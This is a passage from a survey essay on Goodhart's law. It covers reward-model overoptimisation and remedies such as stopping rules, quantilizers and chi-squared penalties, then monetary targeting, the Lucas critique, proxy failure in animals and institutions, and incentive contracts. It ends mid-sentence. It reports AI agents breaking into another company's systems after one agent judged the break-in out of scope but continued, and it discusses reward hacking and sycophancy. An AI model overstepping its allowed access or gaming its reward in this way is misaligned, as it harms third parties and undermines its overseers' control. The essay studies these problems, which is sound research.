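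Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal failure, in which optimisation pushes the answers away from the kind the proxy was trained on. β fell smoothly enough as proxies grew that the researchers could predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size. They also chose the best-of-*n* curve using data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, but Gao and colleagues did so, at least in this setting.

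But the setting was favourable. The goal was itself a model that the researchers could consult as often as they liked. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they really want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but this evidently still leads to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits here too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

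Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but could find no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Both *K*, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and the amount of data limit how much the model can improve. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and in the paper's simplified model they provide no information about any others. An optimiser can at most find the best of those 2*M*, and the best of many draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A developer should therefore let *K* grow in step with log *M*, because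 a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule that concerns data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain, and about 95–96% when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. A straight line explained only 57% for the smallest proxy. However, log *M* did almost as well as its square root (99.0% against 99.2% for the same proxy), so the exact form is less certain than the general shape.

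That shape is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the proxy by collecting more of the same data. Taken literally, the rule means that a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. The theoretical model is more encouraging about harm, because optimising an ideal proxy harder never lowers the true reward. Such a proxy gives each answer the average true reward that the data support, and the gain from optimising it levels off. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw must come from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

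### Stopping without seeing the goal

A researcher with a gold model can measure the goal during optimization and stop when it peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) addresses when to stop if nobody can measure the goal. Its answer treats policies as points and reward functions as directions, as the theorem about unhackable proxies does.

The space of policies has flat walls, like a field. Suppose a walker wants to get as far north as possible (the goal) but has instructions to follow a compass bearing of 60 degrees (the proxy), which is closer to east than to north. At first, every step also takes the walker some way north. Then the walker meets a wall that runs from north-west to south-east, and can get further along the bearing only by following the wall south-east. That loses ground to the north, so the goal starts to fall while the proxy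 is still rising.

If the bearing had been 40 degrees, the walker would have turned the other way at the same wall and gone north-west, which helps the goal. So a small change in the proxy can determine whether there is a Goodhart effect. Each new wall also turns the path further from the proxy's own direction, so the proxy rises more slowly with distance and the risk to the goal grows.

The stopping rule follows from this. If the developer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ, they should stop optimising once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. Going further would make the outcome worse under at least one goal consistent with the developer's beliefs. The developer can continue until the rate has fallen to 17% of its maximum if θ is 10 degrees, but has to stop at 87% if θ is 60 degrees.

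The rule stops both walkers at the wall. This keeps the walker with the 60-degree bearing from going south-east. Continuing would have helped the walker with the 40-degree bearing, but the rule stops that one too, because its progress along the wall is only 9% of full speed and the rule requires 64%.

Karwowski and colleagues found the same thing in experiments on small simulated worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. They generated 30,400 data points, and performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Their rule prevented all of these declines, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, so they recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The rule also offers no reliable protection if the developer underestimates θ. A developer could estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. This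 still requires measuring the goal, but it takes much less work than measuring it continuously.

Neth discusses a looser version, which he calls "chill optimization", in which people optimise the best available proxy, stop if things get worse, then build a better proxy and start again. This needs no estimate of an angle or of how much anything is worth. But somebody has to know whether the goal is going up or down, which Neth thinks is hard in general, because damage may be delayed and a decline may be due to a natural disaster or someone else's interference. An AI system also has to let people switch it off, although he thinks this is arguably easier to arrange than an ideal proxy for every situation.

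Even a well-funded developer can have trouble noticing a problem in a recent model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* recounts how OpenAI missed a problem with sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users, in 2025. Expert testers reported that the model "felt off", but none of the company's deployment tests tracked sycophancy, so it had no measurement that would have turned their unease into a reason to stop.

### Choosing at random from the better options

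*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method that works without a bound on the proxy's error and without anyone watching the goal. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, devised the method, which is called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score on the proxy and chooses at random from, for example, the top 10% or 1%.

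Taylor proved that choosing from the top 10% of actions has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, because discarding the other 90% makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. If a person would cause a serious accident one time in a million, a quantilizer that imitates the top 10% of the person's actions causes one at most once in 100,000. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know what the accident is or why the proxy fails to penalise it.

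Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee. The answer it keeps is one of *n* ordinary answers, so its expected harm is at most *n* times that of a single answer. But *When to use quantilization* explains that, for a given cap on how much more likely any action may become, quantilizing achieves the highest expected proxy score. The best strategy, which a quantilizer follows, is to put as much probability as the cap allows on the top action, then on the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

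Quantilizers partly address a difficulty with Maier and colleagues' proposal. The proposal needs a level of pressure that is clearly safe, but Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some helpful level exists. With a quantilizer, the developer can decide how much risk to accept and calculate the pressure from that.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, though, and it weakens over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer makes ten separate choices, each from the top 10%, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that standard quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

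Quantilizers are also limited in what they can achieve. One might improve on a typical human programmer quite safely. But if only one human attempt in a billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer would have to choose from about the top billionth of attempts to solve it reliably, and the guarantee would then allow a billion times the ordinary risk. The method suits tasks that people already do reasonably well, and is much less useful for those where developers most want superhuman performance.

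### Allowing for errors in the proxy

The other remedy is to improve the proxy itself. One inexpensive way is to train several reward models separately and use them as an ensemble. The developer might take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. If one model overrates a strange answer, the others probably won't. An ensemble doesn't correct mistakes that all the models share. If the people who labelled the data preferred long answers whether or not they were better, every model will learn to score long answers higher. Neth objects more generally that even a whole set of proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

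Another approach is to accept that the proxy is reliable only for familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the goal over the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, an existing way of doing the task. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy gives worse results on the goal than the base policy does.

One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But a system that optimises average speed learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely. Nobody had checked whether the correlation held when cars blocked the ramps, because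 human drivers rarely do this.

The remedy is a penalty for straying from the base policy. If *r* is the correlation, and gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the goal is guaranteed to improve only if the proxy improves by more than 0.6. If the proxy improves by 0.9, the goal improves by at least 0.375. The system can safely move further when the correlation is higher.

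Chatbot developers already penalise KL divergence from the original model, but the χ² penalty differs in two ways. First, χ² is much more sensitive to behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose a system does something 10% of the time. If the base policy does it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.14 and χ² is 0.82. If the base policy does it once in 10,000 times, the KL divergence rises to 0.60, but χ² rises to about 100. Second, the χ² penalty applies to the situations a system reaches as well as to the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

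*Correlated Proxies* reports the following scores on the true goal, where higher is better and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
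| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy without the penalty did worse than the base policy in every task, but adding the penalty made them better than the base policy in all of them. In traffic and glucose control, training on the penalised proxy achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the goal itself. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, probably because the best policies are very unlike the base policy.

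Two details make these results less impressive. The results use the penalty strength that worked best for each task, and choosing it requires knowing the true score, which a real-world developer wouldn't know. There is also no figure for training the chatbot on its goal, because that goal was a larger reward model, which the researchers found could itself be hacked under enough optimization pressure.

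### Training against every plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further. Their system considers every possible goal that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and trains to do as well as it can on whichever of these it currently serves worst. They work out that worst case exactly:

gain in goal ≥ *r* × (gain in proxy) − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

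In the example above, with a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, this guarantees a gain of 0.46, where the older formula guarantees 0.375. But both guarantees become positive at the same point, which here is a proxy gain of 0.6. The new formula therefore gives a better estimate of how much the goal must improve, but it can't guarantee an improvement in any case where the old one doesn't.

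Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five kinds of task, with five training runs for each. In the chatbot task, a model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the goal. Their method had better worst-case scores than the older penalty, but its scores on the actual goal were only competitive. On the chatbot task, it also beat an ensemble of reward models, which improved only slightly on the base policy. For traffic and pandemic control, they also sampled 1,000 possible goals at each of several levels of correlation. Their method had the highest average score and the lowest variance across a wide range of these levels.

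A method that trains for the worst case should do well in the worst case, so the sampled goals are a fairer test, because they include many that are not the worst. But all of them satisfy the assumption that the goal correlates with the proxy to a known degree, and the researchers say there is currently no principled way to choose that degree. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which at least doesn't require access to the true goal. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

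Both guarantees also lapse if the system does something the base policy never does, since no correlation has been established for such behavior. Liu and colleagues found that systems trained with the older penalty still did such things, because the network that estimates how far they have departed from the base policy had too little training. Training that network more thoroughly made the older method safer as well. Liu and colleagues left runs with such behavior out of their worst-case scores and separately reported how often they occurred. That is reasonable, because those runs have no finite worst case, but they are also the runs a safety engineer would most like to know about.

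A variant of the method assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time and acceleration, and that only the weights are uncertain. The worst-case weights show which part of the proxy is easiest to exploit, so a designer can fix it. The variant did best when its list of features was right, and its advantage shrank when the true goal included features missing from the list.

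### Changing the proxy along the way

In all of these methods, the designer still chooses a proxy, or a set of possible goals, before training begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved the omitted-features theorem, also proved that a designer can avoid its conclusion by changing the proxy often enough. At each stage, the proxy should include the feature where a unit of resources currently adds most to the goal and the one where it adds least, while everything else stays fixed.

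In their recommender example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose optimisation has pushed revenue and engagement up to 7 each and left diversity and well-being at 1 each, so the attributes sum to 16. The designers first optimise a proxy made of revenue and diversity, which brings both to 5 and raises the sum to 18. They then do the same with engagement and well-being, which raises the sum to 20, the highest the limit allows.

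Neth objects that this only works if the designers can measure diversity and well-being, and people use proxies because they can't measure such things. The designers would also need to know how much each feature contributes to the goal in every state, which comes close to knowing the goal itself. And they would have to hold the remaining features constant, even though they might not be able to observe them. The proof also relies on Compactness, which Neth rejects. He accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

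Developers of language models do something less demanding. They periodically collect fresh human judgements of what the model now produces and train a new reward model on them. This also lets the system learn about preferences during deployment, which takes it outside the scope of Marklund and colleagues' main theorem. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If *k* rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance *d*, the final gain is higher by β*d* log *k*. The peak is then *k* times as far away and *k* times as high, so four rounds would allow four times the maximum gain.

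This is surely too optimistic for large *k*, as Gao and colleagues recognise. They assume that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Fresh judgements also leave α unchanged, so ordinary noise in the proxy remains. And if people judge answers by how convincing they look, asking them more often will not correct that.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest a more selective approach. Their stopping rule identifies the point at which the remaining uncertainty about the goal starts to matter. At that point, a system could ask people for more information, narrow the angle between proxy and goal, and continue instead of stopping. This would recover some of the reward lost by stopping early, and would reserve human attention for the questions that affect the outcome. They leave most of the work on this approach to future research.

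### Narrower tasks and simpler metrics

Developers could also change what they ask of AI systems. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames recent misbehaviour on how companies train their models. They use reinforcement learning to optimise imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores, and they retrain the entire model for each new kind of task when they could build separate applications for coding or legal work. He suspects that each retraining adds a skill but distorts something else, though he concedes that nobody can be sure with models this complex.

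His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while pursuing a task. One agent wrote in its reasoning log that the break-in was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it, and concluded that they should continue.

Acemoglu favours simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that work only in clearly defined domains. The second idea fits well with the argument about margins of error, because confining a system limits how many of the things people value it can affect. That widens the margin even if the proxy stays the same. For example, a system that drafts contracts and has no internet access cannot break into another company, however badly its proxy represents what its owners want.

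Simpler metrics are less certain to help. A court's decision to accept a filing is harder to fake than a favourable rating from a reward model, but it doesn't measure whether the filing was good for the client. Simplifying a metric usually means omitting more, and an optimiser sacrifices what the metric omits. The two proposals therefore work better together, because a system in a narrow domain has less to sacrifice. Acemoglu offers no experiment to test either proposal. A useful one would train a general model and a confined one on the same legal tasks with the same metric, then have lawyers compare the work.

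## The case that it cannot be avoided in economies and institutions

Most of the remedies in machine learning depend on the developer's control over training. A government that sets a target for banks or schools has much less control, because the banks and schools know the target and do the optimising themselves. The classic example is Britain's experience with the money supply, which prompted Goodhart's remark, though it doesn't fit his law neatly.

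### The British money supply

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England estimated equations for the demand for money. People and companies tend to hold more money when incomes rise, because they spend more, and less when interest rates rise, because they can earn more by putting it elsewhere. If both responses are stable, officials can work out which interest rate will keep money growing at a chosen pace, and roughly how fast incomes will grow alongside it. Hacche recounts in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* that one of the Bank's economists concluded the equations explained the past well enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

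In 1971 the authorities abolished the ceilings on bank lending and the banks' agreement on deposit rates, and planned to control credit through interest rates instead. Goodhart calls the results "troublesome and at times unhappy". Broad money (M3, which counts cash and nearly all bank deposits) grew by roughly a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, much faster than the old equations predicted. Banks now competed for deposits, so when interest rates rose, they raised deposit rates, and customers had less reason to move their money. At times a company could even borrow from one bank and deposit the money with another at a profit, which increased M3 without financing any spending.

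Other countries had similar trouble. He recalls in *Goodhart's law* that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets. But regressional failure would have produced some of that pattern anyway, because the measure with the best past record had probably been lucky. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 also disturbed the figures.

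The timing also doesn't fit the popular version of the story well. West Germany published a monetary target in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975. Britain didn't publish one until July 1976, a year after Goodhart's remark. The British relationship therefore broke down before M3 was a published target, and the main cause was probably the change in the rules for banks.

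When Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor, announced a target of about 12% growth in M3 for the financial year, he was trying to reassure investors as well as control inflation. Davies explains that investors had started to use the money supply to judge whether British economic policy was sound. According to *The 1981 Budget*, the Governor of the Bank pressed the target on Healey, and the Treasury's most senior official, though sceptical, accepted it because it might reassure the markets. *The long road to 1981* gives the same motive for the government's growing interest in targets in the later 1970s. M3 had become a proxy for good government as well as for future inflation, so ministers had a reason to hit the target even if it no longer predicted anything.

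Margaret Thatcher's government took the target more seriously. In March 1980 it published ranges for the next four years, starting with growth of 7–11% in sterling M3 for 1980–81. The actual figure was close to 20%. One reason was the end of the "corset", a control that had penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks had got round it by guaranteeing loans that companies raised elsewhere. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books. M3 then grew faster than credit, because it now reflected borrowing that the corset had kept out of the figures.

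The government then reduced the M3 figure by selling more bonds than it needed to finance its borrowing, which drew deposits out of the banks. Meanwhile, the Bank of England returned the cash to the money markets by buying companies' bills. Goodhart argues more generally that authorities with a target may change their own behaviour, or tolerate manipulation by others, so that they can claim to have met it. The government suspended the M3 target in 1985, revived it briefly with a much higher range, and dropped it in 1987.

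Meanwhile inflation fell from nearly 22% in May 1980 to below 5% in 1983, during a deep recession. Anyone who judged policy by M3 alone would have thought it far too loose. Broad money had become a bad guide, but the government still met its goal of lower inflation, though many people lost their jobs as a result. The episode is good evidence for Goodhart's claim that regularities tend to collapse, but much weaker evidence for Campbell's claim that targets corrupt what they measure.

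### Why a reliable relationship can fail when policy changes

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gives a general reason to expect such breakdowns. The equations in an economic model describe what people decide to do. Those decisions depend on what people expect, which depends partly on how the government behaves. A change of policy will therefore change the equations that economists used to predict its effects.

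One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Imagine a shoemaker who sees the price of shoes rise. Either people want more shoes, in which case it pays to make more, or all prices are going up, in which case it doesn't. The shoemaker can't tell at first, and so makes a few more. If everyone behaves like this, output exceeds its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the effect is half a percentage point of output for each point of surprise:

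output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for many years, with some ups and downs, and everybody expects 2%. An economist who plots the output gap against inflation will find a reliable line, output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1. The government concludes that inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal, and aims for 6%.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output gap forecast from the old line | Actual output gap |
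|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year under the old policy | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| First year of the new policy | 6% | 2% | +2% | +2% |
| Later years | 6% | 6% | +2% | 0 |
| First year after a return to 2% | 2% | 6% | 0 | −2% |

The forecast is right in the first year, which makes the mistake easy to miss. Once people expect 6% inflation, the extra output disappears but the inflation remains. Going back to 2% then requires a year of below-normal output.

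The slope of the line can also change. In Lucas's full model, it depends on how much prices in individual markets vary compared with the general price level. If the two vary equally, the shoemaker attributes half of any unexpected rise in the price of shoes to demand for them. If policy makes the general price level swing three times as widely, its variance becomes nine times as high and the share falls to a tenth. The same inflation surprise then raises output only a fifth as much.

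The critique also implies that a policy can have a larger effect than forecast. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. The standard forecasts assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. If firms know that the credit is usually absent for about five years and then available for one, they will hurry to invest while they can, and he calculates that its effect will be about 4.5 times the standard forecast. In an extreme case, where the credit is frequent but always brief, the effect is about seven times the forecast.

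Lucas still thought that prediction was possible. He accepted that the models of his day made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors, but argued that this did not show they could compare policies. Economists could compare policies if the government followed a stable rule that people understood, because they could then study how behaviour varies with the rule. Policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence", he wrote. This is almost the opposite of the usual advice about gaming, which is to keep the details of the measure secret.

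Economists disagree about how much of the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s the critique explains. Keynesians tested whether changes in policy had altered people's behaviour, and generally looked for other causes. The critique is logically sound, but it doesn't establish how much or how quickly behaviour will change.

### Selection by proxy in animals and institutions

Lucas's argument needs people who form expectations. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that Goodhart effects require nothing of the kind, and that the risk is inherent in any system that pursues a goal. They use "regulator" for anything that rewards or selects others in pursuit of a goal, and "agent" for whatever it rewards or selects, which may be a person, an animal or even a pattern of activity in the brain. They hold that a pressure pushes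 the proxy away from the goal whenever two conditions are met:

- *Feedback*: the regulator rewards or selects agents according to the proxy. The more the agents stand to gain or lose, the greater the pressure.
- *Complexity*: there are many ways to raise the proxy, and some of them do little or nothing for the goal.

A regulator can rarely avoid the problem by rewarding the goal directly, for much the same reasons as an AI designer. To choose consistently, it must also rank its options, which means reducing everything it knows to a single scale. The goal may also be measurable only after the decision is due. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that a journal would like to know, before publishing a finding, whether other scientists can replicate it, but has to decide long before anyone can find out.

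Their biological cases include newborn marsupials. Some mothers give birth to more young than they have teats, and the young must crawl to the pouch and attach themselves to a teat or die. In one case from 1920, 18 newborn opossums reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test in which speed is a proxy for health. Marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant that has put its energy into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly. The trait spreads because infants with strong forearms survive more often, even though none of them intends to cheat.

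In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead, at one cent each. Residents delivered thousands, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, which hunters may have released to breed. Others farmed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

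John and colleagues make a more moderate claim than these cases suggest. They claim only that the pressure is always present, and that the proxy will diverge if nothing counteracts it. Selection acting on the regulator itself can counteract it. Suppose a sales department pays its staff by the number of telephone calls they make, and they cut calls short to fit in more. Revenue falls, and the managers must change the measure or risk bankruptcy. John and colleagues therefore expect proxy failure to last longest in institutions that face no such threat. Ministries are an example, because they do not go out of business when their targets stop working.

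The journal published 20 commentaries with the article. One, by the management scholar Mihnea Moldoveanu, suggests that the problem is worse. Employers hire people who know more about a task than they do, so employees can nearly always find a weakness in the measure. He imagines a saleswoman who brings in $4 million a year and earns a quarterly commission of 10% on the first million, 15% on the second and 20% on anything above that. If she spreads her sales evenly, she earns $400,000. If she delays or hurries contracts so that they all close in one quarter, she earns $650,000 for the same sales. The firm could fix that scheme, but she would probably find the flaw in the next one before the firm did. John and colleagues agree that such a gap in expertise is common, but point out that the problem also arises among the marsupials, where there is no such gap.

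The biologist Peter Nonacs raises a more basic objection, about what the goal is. He argues that a peahen that chooses a mate with a splendid tail is not making a mistake, because her sons will inherit the tail and attract mates of their own. The tail is therefore part of her goal. John and colleagues accept that this description is valid, but reply that proxy failure always depends on whose goal is being considered. A peafowl population without a preference for large tails would waste less energy, even if no individual peahen would gain by giving up that preference.

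That reply weakens the claim that proxy failure is everywhere. If one can describe any system so that nothing in it has failed, the claim depends partly on who is describing the system. This matters less for public institutions because they usually announce their goals. The Hanoi scheme, for example, was understood as a way to reduce the number of rats, not to collect tails.

Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggest pursuing many different goals at once as a defence. The brain does this with hunger, thirst and curiosity, and gets into trouble when one goal dominates, as in addiction. John and colleagues answer that a regulator who combines several measures and chooses consistently is still using a single score, which agents can learn to exploit. They concede that the combined score is usually harder to exploit, and that a regulator may do better by giving up consistency, for example by changing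 the measures over time or giving different teams different ones.

The most useful result of the exchange is a distinction, missing from John and colleagues' original article, between *open* proxy failure, where the measure was poor to begin with, and *closed* proxy failure, where optimising the measure makes it worse. The two can call for opposite responses, but many people who complain about targets don't say which they mean. John and colleagues discuss an objection that quotas for women and minorities do too little against prejudice, for instance because they don't reach the people who suffer most from it. If that is the whole problem, the failure is open, and wider or stricter quotas might help. But if quotas provoke a backlash or make institutions complacent, the failure is closed, and stricter quotas could do more harm.

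### When people start to want the measure

The officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats throughout, but a measure can also change what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person has values that are rich and hard to put into words, comes across a simple version of them, usually a number, and starts to make decisions by the number. The woman with the step counter, for example, may end up caring more about steps than about fitness. This kind of failure is less visible because she isn't cheating and is doing well by her new standard.

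Neth agrees that proxies distort values, but he notes that they help people decide when their real values are too complicated to measure. He therefore thinks it is unclear whether proxies are bad on balance.

Accounting researchers have tested a similar idea on managers, under the name *surrogation*. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler (2012) found that managers tend to treat the measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy, even when the choice that maximises the measure works against the strategy. Paying them by the measure strengthened the tendency. Money can't be the whole explanation, because the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive and when maximising the measure meant giving up money. In a later study by Tayler and others, managers did the same when they merely received a measure that had no special bearing on their pay.

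These experiments also show that the effect varies. Managers were less prone to it when they were paid on several measures of a strategy rather than one, and when they had helped choose the strategy. Discussing the strategy without a say in the choice made no apparent difference. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that letting people explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion of their decisions and their confusion of the measure with the goal. There is some evidence that companies encourage surrogation on purpose. In interviews with 27 managers, another team found that executives design performance dashboards so that staff will concentrate on the measures. Managers believed that this improved results, but their opinion is weak evidence that it did.

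Surrogation can combine with ordinary gaming. Wells Fargo, an American bank, wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by how many products it sold to each customer. Employees opened accounts without customers' knowledge. John and colleagues blame excessive incentives, while Tayler and Michael Harris argue that the bank's leaders had let the sales figure replace the strategy. Both explanations could be right, and the two problems are worse together than either is alone, because a manager who regards the measure as the goal has no reason to look for gaming.

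### Whether the distortion outweighs the gain

These arguments make a strong case that a consequential target will change behaviour in ways its designers did not intend, but they are much less informative about whether people would be better off without it. Suppose a teacher does 60 hours of useful teaching a month, half on skills in the state test and half on other skills. The school introduces a bonus for test scores, and the teacher now works 90 hours: 50 on the tested skills, 15 on the others and 25 on test-taking tricks that teach the pupils nothing. The scores now exaggerate what the pupils have learned, and the untested skills get half as much time. But if an hour on either set of skills is worth the same, useful teaching has risen from 60 hours to 65. If another ten hours moved from the tested skills to the tricks, useful teaching would fall to 55 hours and the bonus would do harm.

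All the arguments in this debate are compatible with both outcomes. Lucas shows that the old relationship between scores and learning may not survive the bonus, and John and colleagues explain why the teacher will discover the tricks, but the number of hours can't be worked out from either argument. John and colleagues say that their hypothesis about complexity still needs rigorous testing, and that they don't know what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like. Economists who have formal models of pay mostly conclude that an employer with a poor measure should attach less money to it, which is a much weaker claim than that measures never help.

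John and colleagues also give an example that favours persistence. Drug companies spent much of the twentieth century finding ways round safety regulations, often successfully, and regulators kept writing new rules. Medicines are still far safer than they were when people sold arsenic as a cure-all. Regulators never found a rule that companies could not evade, but they could see when a drug was hurting patients and could change the rules.

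## The case that institutions can design around it

Economists who study pay mostly assume that a measure will distort behaviour. They treat the distortion as a cost and ask how much an employer should still pay for results on a flawed measure.

### How much to pay for a flawed measure

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) begins with the classic model of pay, where an *agent* takes an action and a *principal* owns the output. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) gives the agent several tasks and describes any performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. Without risk, the model can be written in a few lines.

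Suppose a mechanic at a bus company can repair buses that have broken down or inspect buses that haven't. The mechanic's effort on the two tasks is *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂).

- The goal is *f*·*a*, where *f* lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the company.
- The measure is *g*·*a*, where *g* lists how much a unit of effort on each task raises the measure.
- Effort costs the mechanic ½|*a*|², so each extra unit on a task is harder than the last.
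- The company pays a salary plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of the measure.

The mechanic chooses the effort that maximises *b*(*g*·*a*) − ½|*a*|², which is *a* = *bg*. The net value of the work, to the company and the mechanic together, is the goal minus the cost of effort:

net value = *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|²

The salary and bonus drop out because they only move money from one to the other.

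If a unit of effort is worth 1 on either task, then *f* = (1, 1). Ideally the mechanic would do one unit of each, for a net value of 1. But if the company counts only repairs, then *g* = (1, 0) and the net value is *b* − *b*²/2, which peaks at 0.5 when *b* = 1 and turns negative once *b* passes 2. If the company finds a measure that also gives half credit for inspections, *g* becomes (1, 0.5) and the peak rises to 0.9.

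| Bonus per unit (*b*) | Net value, repairs only | Net value, half credit for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1.50 | −1.13 |

In general, the best bonus achieves a share of the ideal equal to the squared cosine of the angle between *f* and *g*. The angle is 45 degrees for the first measure and about 18 degrees for the second. A past correlation between measure and goal may be a poor guide to this angle, because the angle depends on what the agent can change. For example, depots with quicker repairs may have fewer breakdowns because their buses are newer, which mechanics can't control.

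The strength of the incentive therefore acts like optimisation pressure. Increasing it helps up to a point and then does harm, as in the overoptimisation curves for reward models. A company can tune the incentive by setting a modest bonus and adjusting it after a year.

However, the goal never falls in this example. When the company counts only repairs, the goal equals *b* and keeps rising however large the bonus becomes. Net value falls because the extra repairs take more effort than they are worth, and the company has to pay for that effort if it wants anyone to take the job. This waste is milder than the damage Campbell warned of.

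The company has another reason for restraint if luck also affects the measure, because a mechanic who dislikes risk will want compensation for an uncertain bonus. Economists often model this as a further cost of ½*b*²*R*, where *R* combines the agent's dislike of risk with the variance of the measure. If *R* = 1 for the better of the two measures, its peak value is only 0.5, the same as that of the cruder measure with no noise. A company might sensibly prefer a reliable narrow measure to a broad one that depends on luck.

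A worse performance measure doesn't always call for a smaller bonus. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) consider jobs where, as in real ones, workers care about their careers and good results this year can lead to a tougher target next year. They find that more distortion in the measure may then increase the best bonus.

### When the best bonus is none

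The mechanic would inspect no buses without a bonus, so a bonus for repairs has no inspections to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, assume that people do some useful work without any bonus, and that rewarding one task can draw effort away from another. Their leading case is a teacher whose pupils sit tests of basic skills but not of curiosity or creative thinking. If the test scores contain no noise, their formula for the best bonus amounts to this:

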